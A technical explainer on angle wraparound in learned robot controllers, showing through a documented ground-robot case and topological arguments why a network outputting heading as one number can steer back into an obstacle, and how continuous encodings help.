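# Angle wraparound in learned robot controllers: how a heading stored as a bounded number leads to unsafe steering, and how to find it

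## Heading angles, circles and learned steering policies

Angle wraparound is the jump in a stored angle when a direction passes the point where the numbering of the circle restarts. Suppose a ship records compass headings of 1° and 359°, each one degree from due north. Their ordinary average is (1 + 359)/2 = 180°, which is due south. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (Kulkarni, 2026) opens with this example. The arithmetic is correct for points on a straight line, where 1 and 359 are far apart, but headings lie on a circle.

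The same error occurs when averaging real measurements. Kulkarni takes 24 hourly wind directions from JFK Airport on 15 January 2013, ten of which are north. Their ordinary mean is 232.5°, roughly south-west, if north is written as 360°, but 82.5°, nearly east, if it is written as 0°. A circular mean, which averages the directions as unit vectors, gives 6.3° either way.

The same error can affect a robot's steering. Many controllers store the direction of travel as one number, and some of them are neural networks trained on examples of such numbers. Where neighbouring examples have headings of 1° and 359°, the network may output a number in between, such as 180°, and a robot that has just passed an obstacle may turn round and drive back into it.

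### Headings and the cut

A heading is the direction in which a robot points, or in which its controller tells it to move. On flat ground it is a point on a circle. Writing it as a number requires a zero direction, a direction of positive rotation and a unit. Robotics mostly uses radians, in which a full turn is 2π (about 6.283), a half turn is π (about 3.142) and one degree is about 0.01745. The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a widely used collection of open-source robot software. Its *Standard Units of Measure and Coordinate Conventions* puts zero at east and counts counter-clockwise, whereas a compass bearing starts at north and runs clockwise. Under the ROS convention, on a plan with the x-axis pointing right, a heading of 0 points right, π/2 points up and π points left.

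Adding a full turn to an angle doesn't change its direction, so every heading can be written as infinitely many numbers. For example, 0.1, 6.383 and -6.183 radians are all the same heading. Software picks one of these numbers by restricting angles to an interval 2π long. The two common choices are [0, 2π) and [-π, π), where the square bracket includes the endpoint and the round one excludes it. ROS's *angles package* has a function for each range.

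The cut is the direction at which the two ends of the interval meet. For [0, 2π) it points right, and for [-π, π) it points left. Wraparound happens at the cut, where a small change in heading makes the stored number jump by almost 2π. *On Representation of 3D Rotation in the Context of Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of two directions 2ε apart, one on each side of zero, whose numbers are ε and 2π - ε. With ε = 0.01, the directions are 0.02 radians apart, but their numbers differ by 6.263.

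Whichever interval is used, a rule that gives every direction exactly one angle must jump somewhere. Suppose it never jumped. Over one counter-clockwise turn, the angle would have to increase with the direction, because the other valid angles are whole turns away and reaching one would take a jump. The angle would therefore end 2π higher than it began, giving the starting direction two angles. *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses the interval from 0 to 2π as its motivating example, where the angle tends to 0 on one side of zero rotation and to 2π on the other.

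An engineer can still choose where the jump falls. *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2020) uses two angle functions, one with its cut at zero and one with its cut at half a turn. A good choice is sometimes enough. Zhou and colleagues mention earlier work on robot arms, which got very low errors with joint angles kept within a range that avoided the cut. A vehicle that may have to drive in any direction can't restrict its heading this way.

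### From a vector to an angle

Controllers often compute the heading from a vector, such as the displacement to a goal. The standard function for this is atan2(y, x), which takes the vertical coordinate first. The arctangent of y/x is the same for (1, 1) and (-1, -1) because the ratio is the same, so atan2 uses the signs of both coordinates to find the right quadrant. According to the POSIX Programmer's Manual's *atan2(3p)* page, the result lies between -π and π.

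The output of atan2 jumps at the negative x-axis. The vector (-1, 0.001) gives 3.1406 and the vector (-1, -0.001) gives -3.1406. On the axis itself, the result depends on the sign of zero, because computer arithmetic has both a positive and a negative zero. atan2 returns π if y is positive zero and -π if y is negative zero. Code that wants angles in [0, 2π) adds 2π to the negative results. This moves the jump to the positive x-axis, where (1, 0.001) now gives 0.001 and (1, -0.001) gives 6.282.

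### The wrap function and the wrapped difference

The wrap function brings any angle back into [-π, π):

wrap(a) = ((a + π) mod 2π) - π

Here "mod 2π" means the remainder after division by 2π, from 0 up to but not including 2π. For a = 3π/2, three quarters of a turn counter-clockwise, the sum a + π is 5π/2, the remainder is π/2, and the result is -π/2, a quarter turn clockwise. Both headings are straight down on the plan. Python's % operator returns the required non-negative remainder when the divisor is positive, but C's fmod keeps the sign of its first argument, so a literal translation into C fails for angles below -π.

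The wrapped difference between two headings is wrap(θ₂ - θ₁), the signed turn from the first to the second along the shorter arc. From 359° to 1° the plain difference is -358° and the wrapped difference is +2°.

*Tutorial* (Marowski and Min, 2026), a guide to steering small two-wheeled robots with an overhead camera, includes a hand-written controller that wraps the heading error. The controller stores the measured heading in [0°, 360°) but takes the target heading from atan2, which can return negative angles. A robot facing 350° may therefore have a target of -10°, which is the same direction. The plain difference is -360° and the wrapped difference is zero. The controller turns the robot on the spot while the error exceeds 30° in either direction, so without the wrap it would spin this robot through 330° and leave it 30° off target.

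The wrapped difference also has a jump, between opposite headings. From 0° to 179° it is +179°, and from 0° to 181° it is -179°. At exactly 180° the two arcs are equally long, so the sign is a convention (the formula above gives the negative one). The jump hardly affects a controller correcting small errors, because it is as far as possible from zero error.

### Policies that learn from examples

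A policy is a function u = g(x) that maps what the robot observes, x, to a command, u. Here x might be the robot's position and u a speed and a heading. Marowski and Min wrote their policy by hand. In a learned policy, g is usually a neural network, and training sets its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it.

Imitation learning trains the network on examples of good steering. A human driver or an existing program supplies N pairs, each consisting of an observation xᵢ and the command uᵢ that went with it, and training adjusts the weights until g(xᵢ) comes close to uᵢ. For commands that vary continuously, a common measure of closeness is the mean squared error (MSE):

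MSE = (1/N) Σ ‖g(xᵢ) - uᵢ‖²

*Ratatouille* (2025), on robots that drive among pedestrians, gives this as the standard loss for such commands, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as widely used. The formula does not account for angles wrapping around at 360°. If the example heading is 1° and the network outputs 359°, the robot is off by 2°, but the squared error is 358² instead of 2², about 32,000 times too large. Averaging is also affected, because the number that minimises the mean squared distance to a set of values is their ordinary average. If two examples have practically the same observation but headings of 1° and 359°, the best single output by this measure is 180°, the same mistake as in the ship example.

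A ReLU network, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, alternates two operations. The first is an affine map, which takes weighted sums of the inputs and adds constants. The second is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer usually omits the ReLU.

Such a network is a continuous function, meaning that the change in its output can be kept as small as one likes by keeping the change in its input small enough. Both operations are continuous, and composing continuous functions gives another continuous function, so this holds for any number of layers. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the same reasoning to prove a stronger result, that every ReLU network is continuous and piecewise linear. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) explains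 that the input space divides into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and that the network computes one affine function on each region. Because the network is continuous, these affine functions must agree where their regions meet, so the output cannot jump there as it could if the function were only piecewise continuous.

The small network ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1) shows this behaviour. Its output is 0 for negative x, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1, and stays there. Replacing x with 10x makes the whole rise take place within a tenth of a unit. Larger weights make the ramp steeper, but no finite weights turn it into a step. The same limit applies beyond ReLU because the units of neural networks are typically continuous, as Zhou and colleagues note. A system that picks the highest-scoring heading from a list can jump, but the selection step produces the jump, not the network.

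### The closed loop

A policy runs in a closed loop: observe, command, move one step, repeat. If p stands for the robot's motion over one step, the loop is

u_t = g(x_t), x_{t+1} = p(x_t, u_t)

For each camera frame, the computer in Marowski and Min's system finds each robot's position and heading in the image, works out the wheel commands and sends them, so each command affects the next observation. In training, the examples are fixed and a poor output on one does not affect the others, but on the robot a poor output can lead to a state that the examples never covered. For this reason, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success in the closed loop.

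The cut does not affect the motion itself. It causes harm only where software treats the angle as an ordinary number. In one model in the robot simulator *IR-SIM* (2026), the heading is part of the robot's state. At each step, the simulator moves the robot using the cosine and sine of the heading, adds the turn to the heading, and wraps the result. If the heading is 3.10 radians and the turn is 0.10, the sum is 3.20, which is beyond π, so the stored number becomes -3.083. It has fallen by 6.18 while the robot has turned by less than 6°. The cosine and sine of 3.20 and -3.083 are the same, so the robot still moves in the correct direction at the next step.

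### Where the cut can enter a controller

The commanded heading is one such place. When a policy outputs an angle, its training examples can contain the jump, which a continuous network cannot reproduce. Two positions very close together may call for nearly the same direction but have target angles almost 2π apart.

A jump in the observed heading causes a different problem, because a policy can receive very different inputs for the same pose. In *Around the World*, Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026) trained a policy for a 270-gram four-legged robot whose leg joints rotate without stops, so the joint angles wrap around as headings do. They point out that with raw angles as input, two physically identical poses can produce observations that differ by 2π. The network may then return very different commands, though one command would work for both. The team instead gave the network the sine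 and cosine of each angle, which have no jump.

The jump between -π and +π can also occur in the training loss. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a paper on training robot-arm controllers, describes a target near -π and a prediction near +π. The arm would be almost in the right position, but the plain difference between the angles is close to 2π, so training on it pushes the prediction the long way round the circle. *RingNav* (2026), a system that estimates a robot's heading from camera images, measures error as |wrap(a - b)|, the size of the wrapped difference.

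Many tools for checking a controller analyze ranges of states at once and describe each range by its lowest and highest values. Headings within 1° of north are stored as numbers from 0° to 1° and from 359° up to 360°. The only single range that contains them all runs from 0° to 360°, which includes every heading. A tool that describes headings this way may report a danger that the robot does not pose.

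The documented case is a ground robot with a learned controller, from Rober, Katz and colleagues' *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022). The wraparound cut is in the robot's commanded heading.

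## A ground robot that steers back into the obstacle it has passed

Rober and colleagues were studying verification methods, which prove that a robot with a given neural-network policy, starting in one region, will not enter another. In 2022 they tried their methods on a small simulated ground robot, and the results happened to show the wraparound fault. The paper appeared the following year in the IEEE Open Journal of Control Systems.

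### The robot and the rule it imitates

The robot is a point on a plane with position (x, y). Once a second, the policy takes in the position and outputs a speed v and a heading θ, and the robot moves in a straight line:

x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t cos θ_t

y_{t+1} = y_t + v_t sin θ_t

The robot's state does not include a heading, so the robot can move in any direction at any step. An obstacle sits at the origin, and the avoid set around it is the square [-1, 1]². The robot should travel from left to right around the obstacle.

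The policy learned this from a steering field, a formula that assigns a velocity to every position:

u_x = clip(1 + 2x/(x² + y²), -1, 1)

u_y = clip(y/(x² + y²) + 2 sign(y) · e^(-x/2-2)/(1 + e^(-x/2-2))², -1, 1)

clip(a, -1, 1) limits a to the range from -1 to 1, and sign(y) is 1 above the x-axis and -1 below it. The first line moves the robot to the right and slows it as it approaches the obstacle head-on. On the x-axis, the rightward velocity is 0.6 at x = -5 and zero at x = -2. To the right of the origin, it is always 1, the maximum.

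The second line moves the robot away from the x-axis, upwards if it is above and downwards if it is below. Its last term is a sideways push that peaks at 0.5 at x = -4, in front of the obstacle, and fades on either side. It never quite reaches zero, so there is still a small push away from the axis behind the obstacle, and its direction flips at the axis. (Anyone reproducing the field should take the exponent from this version. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, print +2 in place of -2, which would put the strongest push at x = 4, where the robot has already passed the obstacle.)

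To get training examples for this robot, Rober and colleagues converted each velocity (u_x, u_y) into a speed and a heading. The speed is the vector's length, and the heading is its direction, stored as a number between 0 and 2π. For example, the field's velocity at (-5, 0.5) is about (0.60, 0.49), which gives a speed of 0.78 and a heading of 0.68 radians, or 39° above the x-axis.

The network had three hidden layers of 10 ReLU units each, for a total of 272 weights and constants. The team trained it on 1.01 million points from the square [-6, 6]², sampling more densely in critical regions such as the area around the avoid set. Training ran for 250 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 512, with mean squared error as the loss.

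### Collision sets on the wrong side

To check the trained policy, the team computed its backprojection sets for the avoid set. A backprojection set contains every state from which the policy drives the robot into a target region in a given number of steps. The algorithm worked backwards from the obstacle one step at a time, and at each step it computed a rectangle guaranteed to contain every such state, and possibly some harmless ones. If none of the rectangles touches the region where the robot starts, the robot can't hit the obstacle within the number of steps computed.

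The starting region was a box one unit on a side, centred on (-5, 1). The team computed nine steps, and none of the nine rectangles touched the avoid set. The policy therefore passed, which means that a robot starting anywhere in that box stays out of the avoid set for nine seconds.

But the rectangles extended further and further to the right, behind the obstacle, where the robot should be driving away. If a policy avoids an obstacle, few states should lead into it, and those should be close by. For the sets to grow to the right, the policy had to be sending the robot left from some positions near the x-axis.

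The team also had a linear version of the robot for comparison. It follows the same steering field around the same obstacle, but its network outputs the two velocity components directly, and each step adds them to the position. Its sets stayed close to the obstacle.

That makes the angle an obvious suspect, since the linear version has none. It is a clue and not a controlled comparison, though, because the two versions differ in much else:

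| | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
| Network output | velocity components | speed and heading |
| Hidden layers | two, of 10 units each | three, of 10 units each |
| Training points | 100,000, spread uniformly over [-10, 10]² | 1.01 million from [-6, 6]², denser in critical regions |
| Epochs and batch size | 20 epochs, batches of 32 | 250 epochs, batches of 512 |
| Network in the analysis | approximated by linear bounds | encoded exactly |
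| Collision sets | close to the obstacle | extending to the right |

Most of these differences should have favoured the nonlinear version. It had a larger network, ten times as many examples and more than ten times as many passes through them, so too little training is an unlikely explanation for its stranger behaviour. The analysis also encoded its network exactly, so whatever looseness the rectangles had came from elsewhere: from approximating the motion, and from boxing in each set before taking the next step back. (Such looseness can be large. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, have since obtained sets more than 40 times smaller than the 2022 approach gives on a harder vehicle model.)

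The team also used the linear robot to test whether their method catches a bad policy. They trained one on a modified field that steers the robot into the obstacle from some positions. This time the sets spread to the starting box, and the method correctly refused to certify the policy. In the earlier paper's version of this test, the planted bug was along the line y = -x, and the robot reached the avoid set in six seconds. Nobody had planted the wraparound fault, and the pass-or-fail result did not reveal it.

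### What the team found

A rectangle that may contain harmless states can't prove that a fault exists. Rober and colleagues therefore sampled states from the first set, which is one step away from the obstacle, and simulated the real policy from each. Some of the robots ended up in the avoid set, which confirmed that the policy can cause collisions. These robots started near the x-axis, in positions where the policy sent them left.

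The team traced this to how they had stored the heading. Behind the obstacle, the steering field points almost exactly right on both sides of the x-axis. Just above the axis it points slightly upwards, so the stored number is a little over 0. Just below, it points slightly downwards, so the number is a little under 2π. When a network is trained on both, its output has to change from one number to the other as the robot crosses the axis, and on the way it passes through π, which is due left.

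ReLU networks are continuous, so the paper's conclusion holds. However, the paper describes them as "piecewise continuous", which would allow a jump from 0 to 2π.

The simulations show directly that the robot collides, but the cause is inferred from the encoding and the shape of the field. The team did not test this inference by retraining the same network with a different encoding. The inference is still strong, because the numbers can be worked out from the field.

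### One step from (1.5, 0)

The following example places a robot at (1.5, 0), half a unit behind the avoid set. The results are calculated from the steering field, not measured on the trained network.

The rightward velocity before clipping is 1 + 3/2.25 = 2.33, which clip reduces to 1. For a position just above the axis, y is practically zero, so only the sideways push remains in the second line. With x = 1.5 the exponent is -2.75, and the push is

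2 × 0.0639/1.0639² ≈ 0.113

The velocity is therefore (1, 0.113) just above the axis and (1, -0.113) just below it. Both have a speed of about 1.006. The headings are:

- just above: arctan(0.113) ≈ 0.11 radians, or 6.4° above due right
- just below: 2π - 0.11 ≈ 6.17 radians, or 6.4° below due right

These directions are 13° apart, and either one takes the robot safely away. The stored numbers are 6.06 apart, and halfway between them is (0.11 + 6.17)/2 = 3.14, or π. The speed is the same on both sides, and nothing causes the network to lower it in between. At the halfway point the robot therefore drives left at full speed, from x = 1.5 to x = 1.5 - 1.006 ≈ 0.49, which is well inside the avoid set.

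At a speed of 1, any heading between 120° and 240° takes the robot into the square, because it moves at least half a unit to the left (cos θ ≤ -0.5) and not far enough up or down to miss. That range covers 2.09 of the 6.06 radians that the output has to cross in the transition band, the thin region where it moves between the two numbers. If the output changes at a steady rate across the band, about a third of the band's width at x = 1.5 leads to a collision in one step.

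The same calculation shows why the linear version doesn't steer back into the obstacle. Its network has to get from (1, 0.113) to (1, -0.113), and the halfway point is (1, 0). The robot drives straight to the right and ends up at (2.5, 0), further from the obstacle than before.

A robot that starts further back takes more steps to collide. At x = 3, the headings on either side of the axis are 0.06 and 6.23, and their midpoint is again π. One step left brings the robot to about x = 2, and a second brings it to x = 0.994, just inside the edge of the square. Each additional step adds about one unit to the distance from which a collision is possible, which matches the rectangles' movement to the right.

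Longer routes to a collision are much less common, however. After its first step, the robot has to land in the transition band again, or the policy will give it a correct heading and it will drive away. Only headings very close to π keep the robot near enough to the axis for this to happen. The states that lead to a collision in two steps therefore fill a far smaller part of the band than the one-step states do.

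### Certified safe, with the fault still there

The nine-step certificate is correct, but it covers one starting box, and robots from that box don't go near the fault. The box lies above the x-axis, between y = 0.5 and y = 1.5, and the steering field always moves a robot away from the axis. A robot that starts at (-5, 0.5), on the bottom edge of the box, and follows the field exactly is at about (1.5, 5.4) after nine steps. By the time it reaches the x-coordinates of the dangerous positions behind the obstacle, it is more than five units above them.

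Under this field, no robot coming from the left at a reasonable distance from the axis should end up there. The fault matters for a robot that starts behind the obstacle or ends up there through some disturbance, such as a collision with another vehicle or an error in its position estimate. Those circumstances are narrow in this example, but people reuse policies, and a certificate for one starting box does not guarantee safety from another. A starting box that contained the states the team sampled could not pass a sound check, because the robot collides when it starts from them.

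Rober and colleagues write that if they had stored headings between -π and π, the fault would have been on the negative x-axis, the side from which the robot approaches. The sets would then have moved left until they met the starting box, and the system would have been unsafe.

The first half of this is easy to check at (1.5, 0), behind the obstacle. The two headings there become 0.11 and -0.11, the halfway point is 0, and the robot drives away to the right as it should. The behaviour on the approach side is a prediction, because the team did not train a network with that interval. Their starting box also begins half a unit above the axis, so the sets would have had to spread upwards as well as left to reach the box.

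## Why a continuous policy must output the wrong headings

Rober and colleagues found the fault in one trained network. More examples, a larger network or a different angle interval cannot remove it near the obstacle as long as the network outputs the heading as a single number. The proof needs little more than the continuity of the output and has two parts, one about crossing a line and one about going around a loop.

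### Crossing the line behind the obstacle

Let h(y) be the heading that the network outputs at height y when x = 1.5, half a unit behind the avoid set. Suppose the network has learned its examples well enough that h is about 0.1 at some point above the x-axis and about 6.2 at some point below it. Because h is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that it takes every value between these two somewhere between the two points, including π/2 (up), π (left) and 3π/2 (down).

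The theorem also applies along curved paths, so every route from the upper point to the lower one passes through a position where the command is π. These positions form an unbroken barrier between the two points. Because the policy is continuous, positions near the barrier get headings close to π, so the positions where the heading leads to a collision fill a strip of nonzero width around the barrier.

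The only assumption about training is that the network is roughly right at one point on each side. An accurate network is more likely to satisfy this than an inaccurate one.

Training can change the width of the transition band. If the output changes by 6.1 radians over a band of width w, its average slope there is 6.1/w radians per unit of length, which is 12.2 for w = 0.5 and 610 for w = 0.01. A network whose slope never exceeds L therefore has a band at least 6.1/L wide. Each weight matrix in a ReLU network has a largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and the network's slope is at most the product of these factors. The ground robot's network has four weight matrices, so a band 0.5 wide requires an average factor of at least 1.9 per matrix, and a band 0.01 wide requires about 5.

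At x = 1.5, about a third of the band leads to a collision in one step, so the dangerous strip is about 0.17 units high in the wide band and 0.003 in the narrow one. A robot that moves one unit per step will usually jump over the narrow strip. Better training makes the collision rarer, but a robot that lands in the strip still gets the same wrong headings.

*Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect on simple one-variable functions with a jump. Its ordinary networks, trained with mean squared error, output every intermediate value between the training samples on either side of the jump.

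### Numbering the headings around a loop

The argument so far depends on which numbers represent the headings in the training examples. When headings are stored between -π and π, the examples on the two sides of (1.5, 0) contain nearly equal numbers. Perhaps some choice of numbers would remove every jump at once.

Whether one exists depends on the winding number, which is how many full turns the heading makes while the position goes once around a closed loop. Adding up the wrapped differences in heading between successive, closely spaced points around the loop and dividing by 2π gives this number. It is a whole number because the heading ends where it began.

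If the winding number is 1, the problem is the same as in numbering the circle. A continuous output that followed the heading once around the loop would end 2π higher than it started. But the output depends only on the position, so it must return to its starting value when the position does. The loop is only a way of examining the policy, and the robot never has to drive around it.

In *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, Xiang and Li prove that any continuous function that maps rotations in the plane to angles must be wrong by exactly half a turn for some rotation. Suppose the rotation goes through one full turn, so that the true angle rises from 0 to 2π. The turn ends at the rotation where it began, so the function's output returns to its starting value. The true angle minus the output therefore changes continuously and ends 2π higher than it started.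 Any interval of length 2π contains an odd multiple of π, so the difference must equal one at some rotation, and there the output points in the opposite direction to the true heading.

The same proof works for a steering policy. On a loop with winding number 1, a continuous policy that outputs a single number must command the exact opposite of the desired heading at some point.

### The winding number of the robot's steering field

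The following calculation applies this to the steering field that the ground robot imitated. It uses the formula, not a trained network.

The sign(y) term makes the field jump at the x-axis, so counting turns requires a rule for jumps. The natural rule is to take the shorter arc between the two directions, because the direction follows that arc if the velocity changes in a straight line from its value on one side to its value on the other. At (-1.5, 0), the velocity is (-0.33, 0.35) just above the axis and (-0.33, -0.35) just below, so the halfway velocity points due left. At (-3, 0), it is (0.33, 0.47) above and (0.33, -0.47) below, so the halfway velocity points due right. At (-2, 0), the halfway velocity is zero, and the formula also gives zero if sign(0) is 0.

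Each loop runs counter-clockwise around the obstacle, starting just above the x-axis at x = 1.5. The field always has an upward component above the axis and a downward component below it, so the heading can't make a full turn within either half-plane, and only its values at the axis matter. The table compares a loop that crosses the negative x-axis at x = -1.5, between (-2, 0) and the obstacle, with one that crosses at x = -3.

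| Part of the loop | Change in heading, crossing at -1.5 | Change in heading, crossing at -3 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half, from right to left | +127.5° | +48.3° |
| Down across the negative x-axis | +92.2° | -109.4° |
| Lower half, from left to right | +127.5° | +48.3° |
| Up across the positive x-axis | +12.8° | +12.8° |
| Total | 360° | 0° |
| Winding number | 1 | 0 |

The two loops differ because only the outer one encloses (-2, 0). Along a loop around only that point, the heading makes one turn in the opposite direction to its turn around the obstacle, so the two turns cancel on the outer loop.

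On the outer loop, the interval [-π, π) avoids wraparound, because the heading never points due left there. On the inner loop no interval does. More elaborate schemes fail as well, such as adding 2π to the headings in one part of the plane. The engineer can only decide where the jump goes:

- With the cut at due right, the jump is on the positive x-axis, behind the obstacle, as in the documented case.
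- With the cut at due left, it is on the negative x-axis between (-2, 0) and the obstacle. At (-1.4, 0) the two headings are 2.48 and -2.48 and the speed is 0.54. Halfway between them the command is 0, which takes the robot to about (-0.86, 0), inside the avoid set.
- With the cut at straight up, it is wherever the field points straight up. Outside the avoid set, this is a quarter of a circle running from (-2, 0) to the square's upper left corner. At (-1.4, 0.92), on this arc, the speed is 0.66, and one of the headings that the network passes through is due right. That takes the robot to (-0.74, 0.92), which is also inside.

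The jump must also extend all the way to the obstacle, because even a loop along the edge of the square has winding number 1. The field points out of the square everywhere on that edge, so the opposite heading leads into the square. By Xiang and Li's argument, any continuous network that outputs the heading as one number must command the opposite heading somewhere on the edge, however it was trained. A robot may never visit that position, but the network gives nearly the same command at positions just outside the edge.

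### Continuous encodings

The alternative is to write the heading as more than one number. Zhou and colleagues define such an encoding as a pair of functions, g and f. The function g turns each member of the original space, here the circle of headings, into a list of real numbers, and f turns the list back, so that f(g(x)) = x for every x. The encoding is continuous if g is continuous. The condition is on g because g produces the network's training targets.

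A single angle fails this test because it jumps at the cut, and any other single number would fail too. A continuous g that gave every heading its own number would match the circle, point for point, with an interval of the number line. This is impossible because removing a point from the middle of an interval splits it in two, while removing a point from a circle leaves it in one piece.

The cosine-sine encoding, g(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ), is continuous. Headings 0.01 radians above and below due right become (0.99995, 0.01) and (0.99995, -0.01), which are only 0.02 apart. The function f recovers the heading with atan2.

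A network that outputs this pair can follow the heading through a full turn around the obstacle. It must then output (0, 0), where the heading is undefined, at some point inside the loop, but that point can lie inside the avoid set. Any continuous network that follows the field around (-2, 0) must also output (0, 0) somewhere near that point, this time outside the avoid set, because the field splits there between passing above and below the obstacle.

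The problem is harder for drones and robot arms, which rotate in three dimensions. Zhou and colleagues show that four or fewer numbers cannot encode these rotations continuously. This rules out Euler angles, which describe a rotation as three successive turns, and quaternions, which use four numbers and in which q and -q stand for the same rotation. The proof uses a known result from topology that the space of 3D rotations has the same shape as real projective space, which fits into five dimensions without crossing itself but not into four.

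Five numbers are enough to encode a 3D rotation continuously, and six allow simpler formulas. The six-number encoding keeps the first two columns of the 3 × 3 rotation matrix. The decoding function f turns these columns into perpendicular vectors of length 1 and computes the third column as their cross product. In Zhou and colleagues' basic test, errors with five or six numbers stayed below 2°, while some errors with the older encodings reached 180°.

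Topology limits hand-written rules as well as networks. *What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner* (Sevincel, 2026) describes each planning problem in a coordinate frame whose first axis runs from start to goal and whose second axis is perpendicular to the first. By the hairy ball theorem, no continuous rule can choose a perpendicular for every direction in space, so the paper's rule jumps for some directions of travel. The jump did little harm. Using the frame raised the share of collision-free paths from 14.6% to 51.1%, and three separate methods for handling the leftover rotation about the first axis each added less than one percentage point. The harm a jump does has to be measured, because a topological proof shows only that the jump must exist.

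### When the input is symmetric

Even a continuous encoding can fail if different rotations produce the same input. For example, a plain rectangular cart seen from above looks the same after half a turn. Suppose a network estimates the cart's heading from the image, and its answer counts as correct if it is either the true heading or the opposite one. As the cart turns from 0° to 180°, a continuous output that stayed correct would also have to turn by 180°. But the final image is identical to the first, so the output must be the same as at the start. The network must therefore output a wrong heading at some point in the turn, even if it encodes the heading as a cosine and a sine.

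Xiang and Li prove the three-dimensional version, in which the five-number and six-number encodings fail. They tested it on a point cloud, a set of points in space, that looks the same after half a turn about any of three axes. Their network ignored the order of the points, so it gave the same output for all of these rotations. With the six-number encoding, its mean error was 4.5° and its largest was 116°, compared with a largest error of 3.7° on a cloud without symmetry. The ground robot's policy doesn't have this problem because its input is a position, and no two positions give the same input.

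### Policies that escape the argument

The intermediate value argument applies only when the set of states is connected. A policy that stores one command for each cell of a grid can switch from 0.1 to 6.2 between neighbouring cells without outputting any value in between. Finite-precision arithmetic does not let a continuous policy skip those values in the same way, because a band 0.01 wide still contains millions of positions that a computer can store.

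The fault also requires a continuous output, so a policy that picks the highest-scoring heading from a list (an operation called argmax) can avoid it. Its command can switch directly from 0.1 to 6.2 radians as the robot crosses the axis. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) includes classification among its methods for handling the boundary at 0° and 360°.

Florence and colleagues use a policy that selects a command without a fixed list. Its network takes an observation and a candidate command and returns a number called the energy, and the policy searches for the command with the lowest energy. They prove that such a policy can represent a jump exactly, although the energy is continuous. Their proof constructs the energy using the distance from each observation-command pair to the graph of the desired function. At a jump, two commands share the lowest energy, and on either side one of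 them has lower energy than the other.

They also tested the method on a simulated particle that must switch to a second goal once it is near the first, a task designed to isolate the effect of a jump. With 2,000 demonstrations, the energy-based policies reached 95% success in up to 16 dimensions, while networks trained with mean squared error did so only in up to 8. The energy-based policies typically need more computation in both training and use.

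Xiang and Li offer another solution, which combines two continuous angle functions with a selector. One function is correct for headings within 120° of zero, and the other for headings at least 60° from zero. Each gives wrong headings in its remaining range, where it goes the long way around the circle. These wrong ranges don't overlap, so the selector can always choose a correct function. If it switches where both are correct, the robot's direction does not jump. In three dimensions, three quaternion functions are provably too few, but four are enough.

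Drawing commands at random only partly avoids this problem. On the axis behind the obstacle, a random policy could command 0.1 half the time and 6.2 the other half, and both are safe. However, the sampler is often a continuous function of the position and some random noise. If the noise is held fixed while the position crosses the axis, the command must again pass through π. This can happen at different positions for different noise values, so at any one position only a small share of the draws may be dangerous.

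The same trade-off appears when the position is fixed and the noise varies. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, show that a sampler covering many separate groups of commands must either change its output sharply as the noise varies or produce some commands that fall between the groups. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved that networks that turn Gaussian noise directly into outputs need steep slopes to fit separate groups. In their experiments, diffusion models, which build up each sample over many steps, did not have this limitation.

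Sampling in a single step can bring back the original fault. *PosePlaner* (2026), a system for refining estimates of camera position and rotation, uses flow matching, in which a network learns velocities that carry random noise to the desired output. The paper derives that taking only one step returns the average of the possible targets, which for headings of 0.1 and 6.2 is again about π. (This is exact for squared error. The loss printed in the paper uses absolute error, for which the result would be a median.)

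Finally, a policy may never have to reproduce the jump. Above the x-axis, the field's headings are all strictly between 0 and π, so neither of the two common intervals has its cut among them. A network trained only on those positions has no jump to learn, and the argument does not show what the network would command below the axis. Similarly, if a wall filled the gap between (-2, 0) and the obstacle, the whole jump for the interval [-π, π) would be inside the wall, where the robot cannot go.

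## Wraparound and the real choice between left and right

A jump in a policy's training data can come from the task as well as from the cut. A robot facing an obstacle should pass on the left if it is slightly left of centre and on the right if it is slightly right of centre. The correct command changes abruptly between these positions, however the software represents it. A point where the correct behaviour splits like this is called a bifurcation.

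The ground robot's steering field jumps behind the obstacle because of wraparound, and in front of it because of a bifurcation, where the robot has to choose between left and right. A better encoding removes the first jump, but at the second it can only change which command the network outputs in the transition between left and right.

### A test with unit vectors

When two neighbouring states have stored headings θ₁ and θ₂ that are far apart, the jump is wraparound if the unit vectors (cos θ₁, sin θ₁) and (cos θ₂, sin θ₂) nearly agree, and a bifurcation if they still differ. The distance between the vectors is 2 sin(d/2), where d is the size of the wrapped difference, so it runs from 0 for identical headings to 2 for opposite ones.

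The table shows the test applied to the steering field at four points on the x-axis, using the headings just above and just below each point.

| Position | Numbers in [0, 2π) | Numbers in [-π, π) | Angle between headings | Distance between unit vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 0.11 and 6.17 | 0.11 and -0.11 | 13° | 0.22 |
| (-1.5, 0) | 2.34 and 3.95 | 2.34 and -2.34 | 92° | 1.44 |
| (-2, 0) | 1.57 and 4.71 | 1.57 and -1.57 | 180° | 2.00 |
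| (-5, 0) | 0.66 and 5.62 | 0.66 and -0.66 | 76° | 1.23 |

At (1.5, 0), behind the obstacle, almost the whole jump disappears. The remaining 13° between the two headings is a real split, because the field's sideways push changes direction at the axis, but the heading halfway between them is due right, which is safe. When the vectors differ moderately, it is worth checking whether the robot could safely follow the direction halfway between them.

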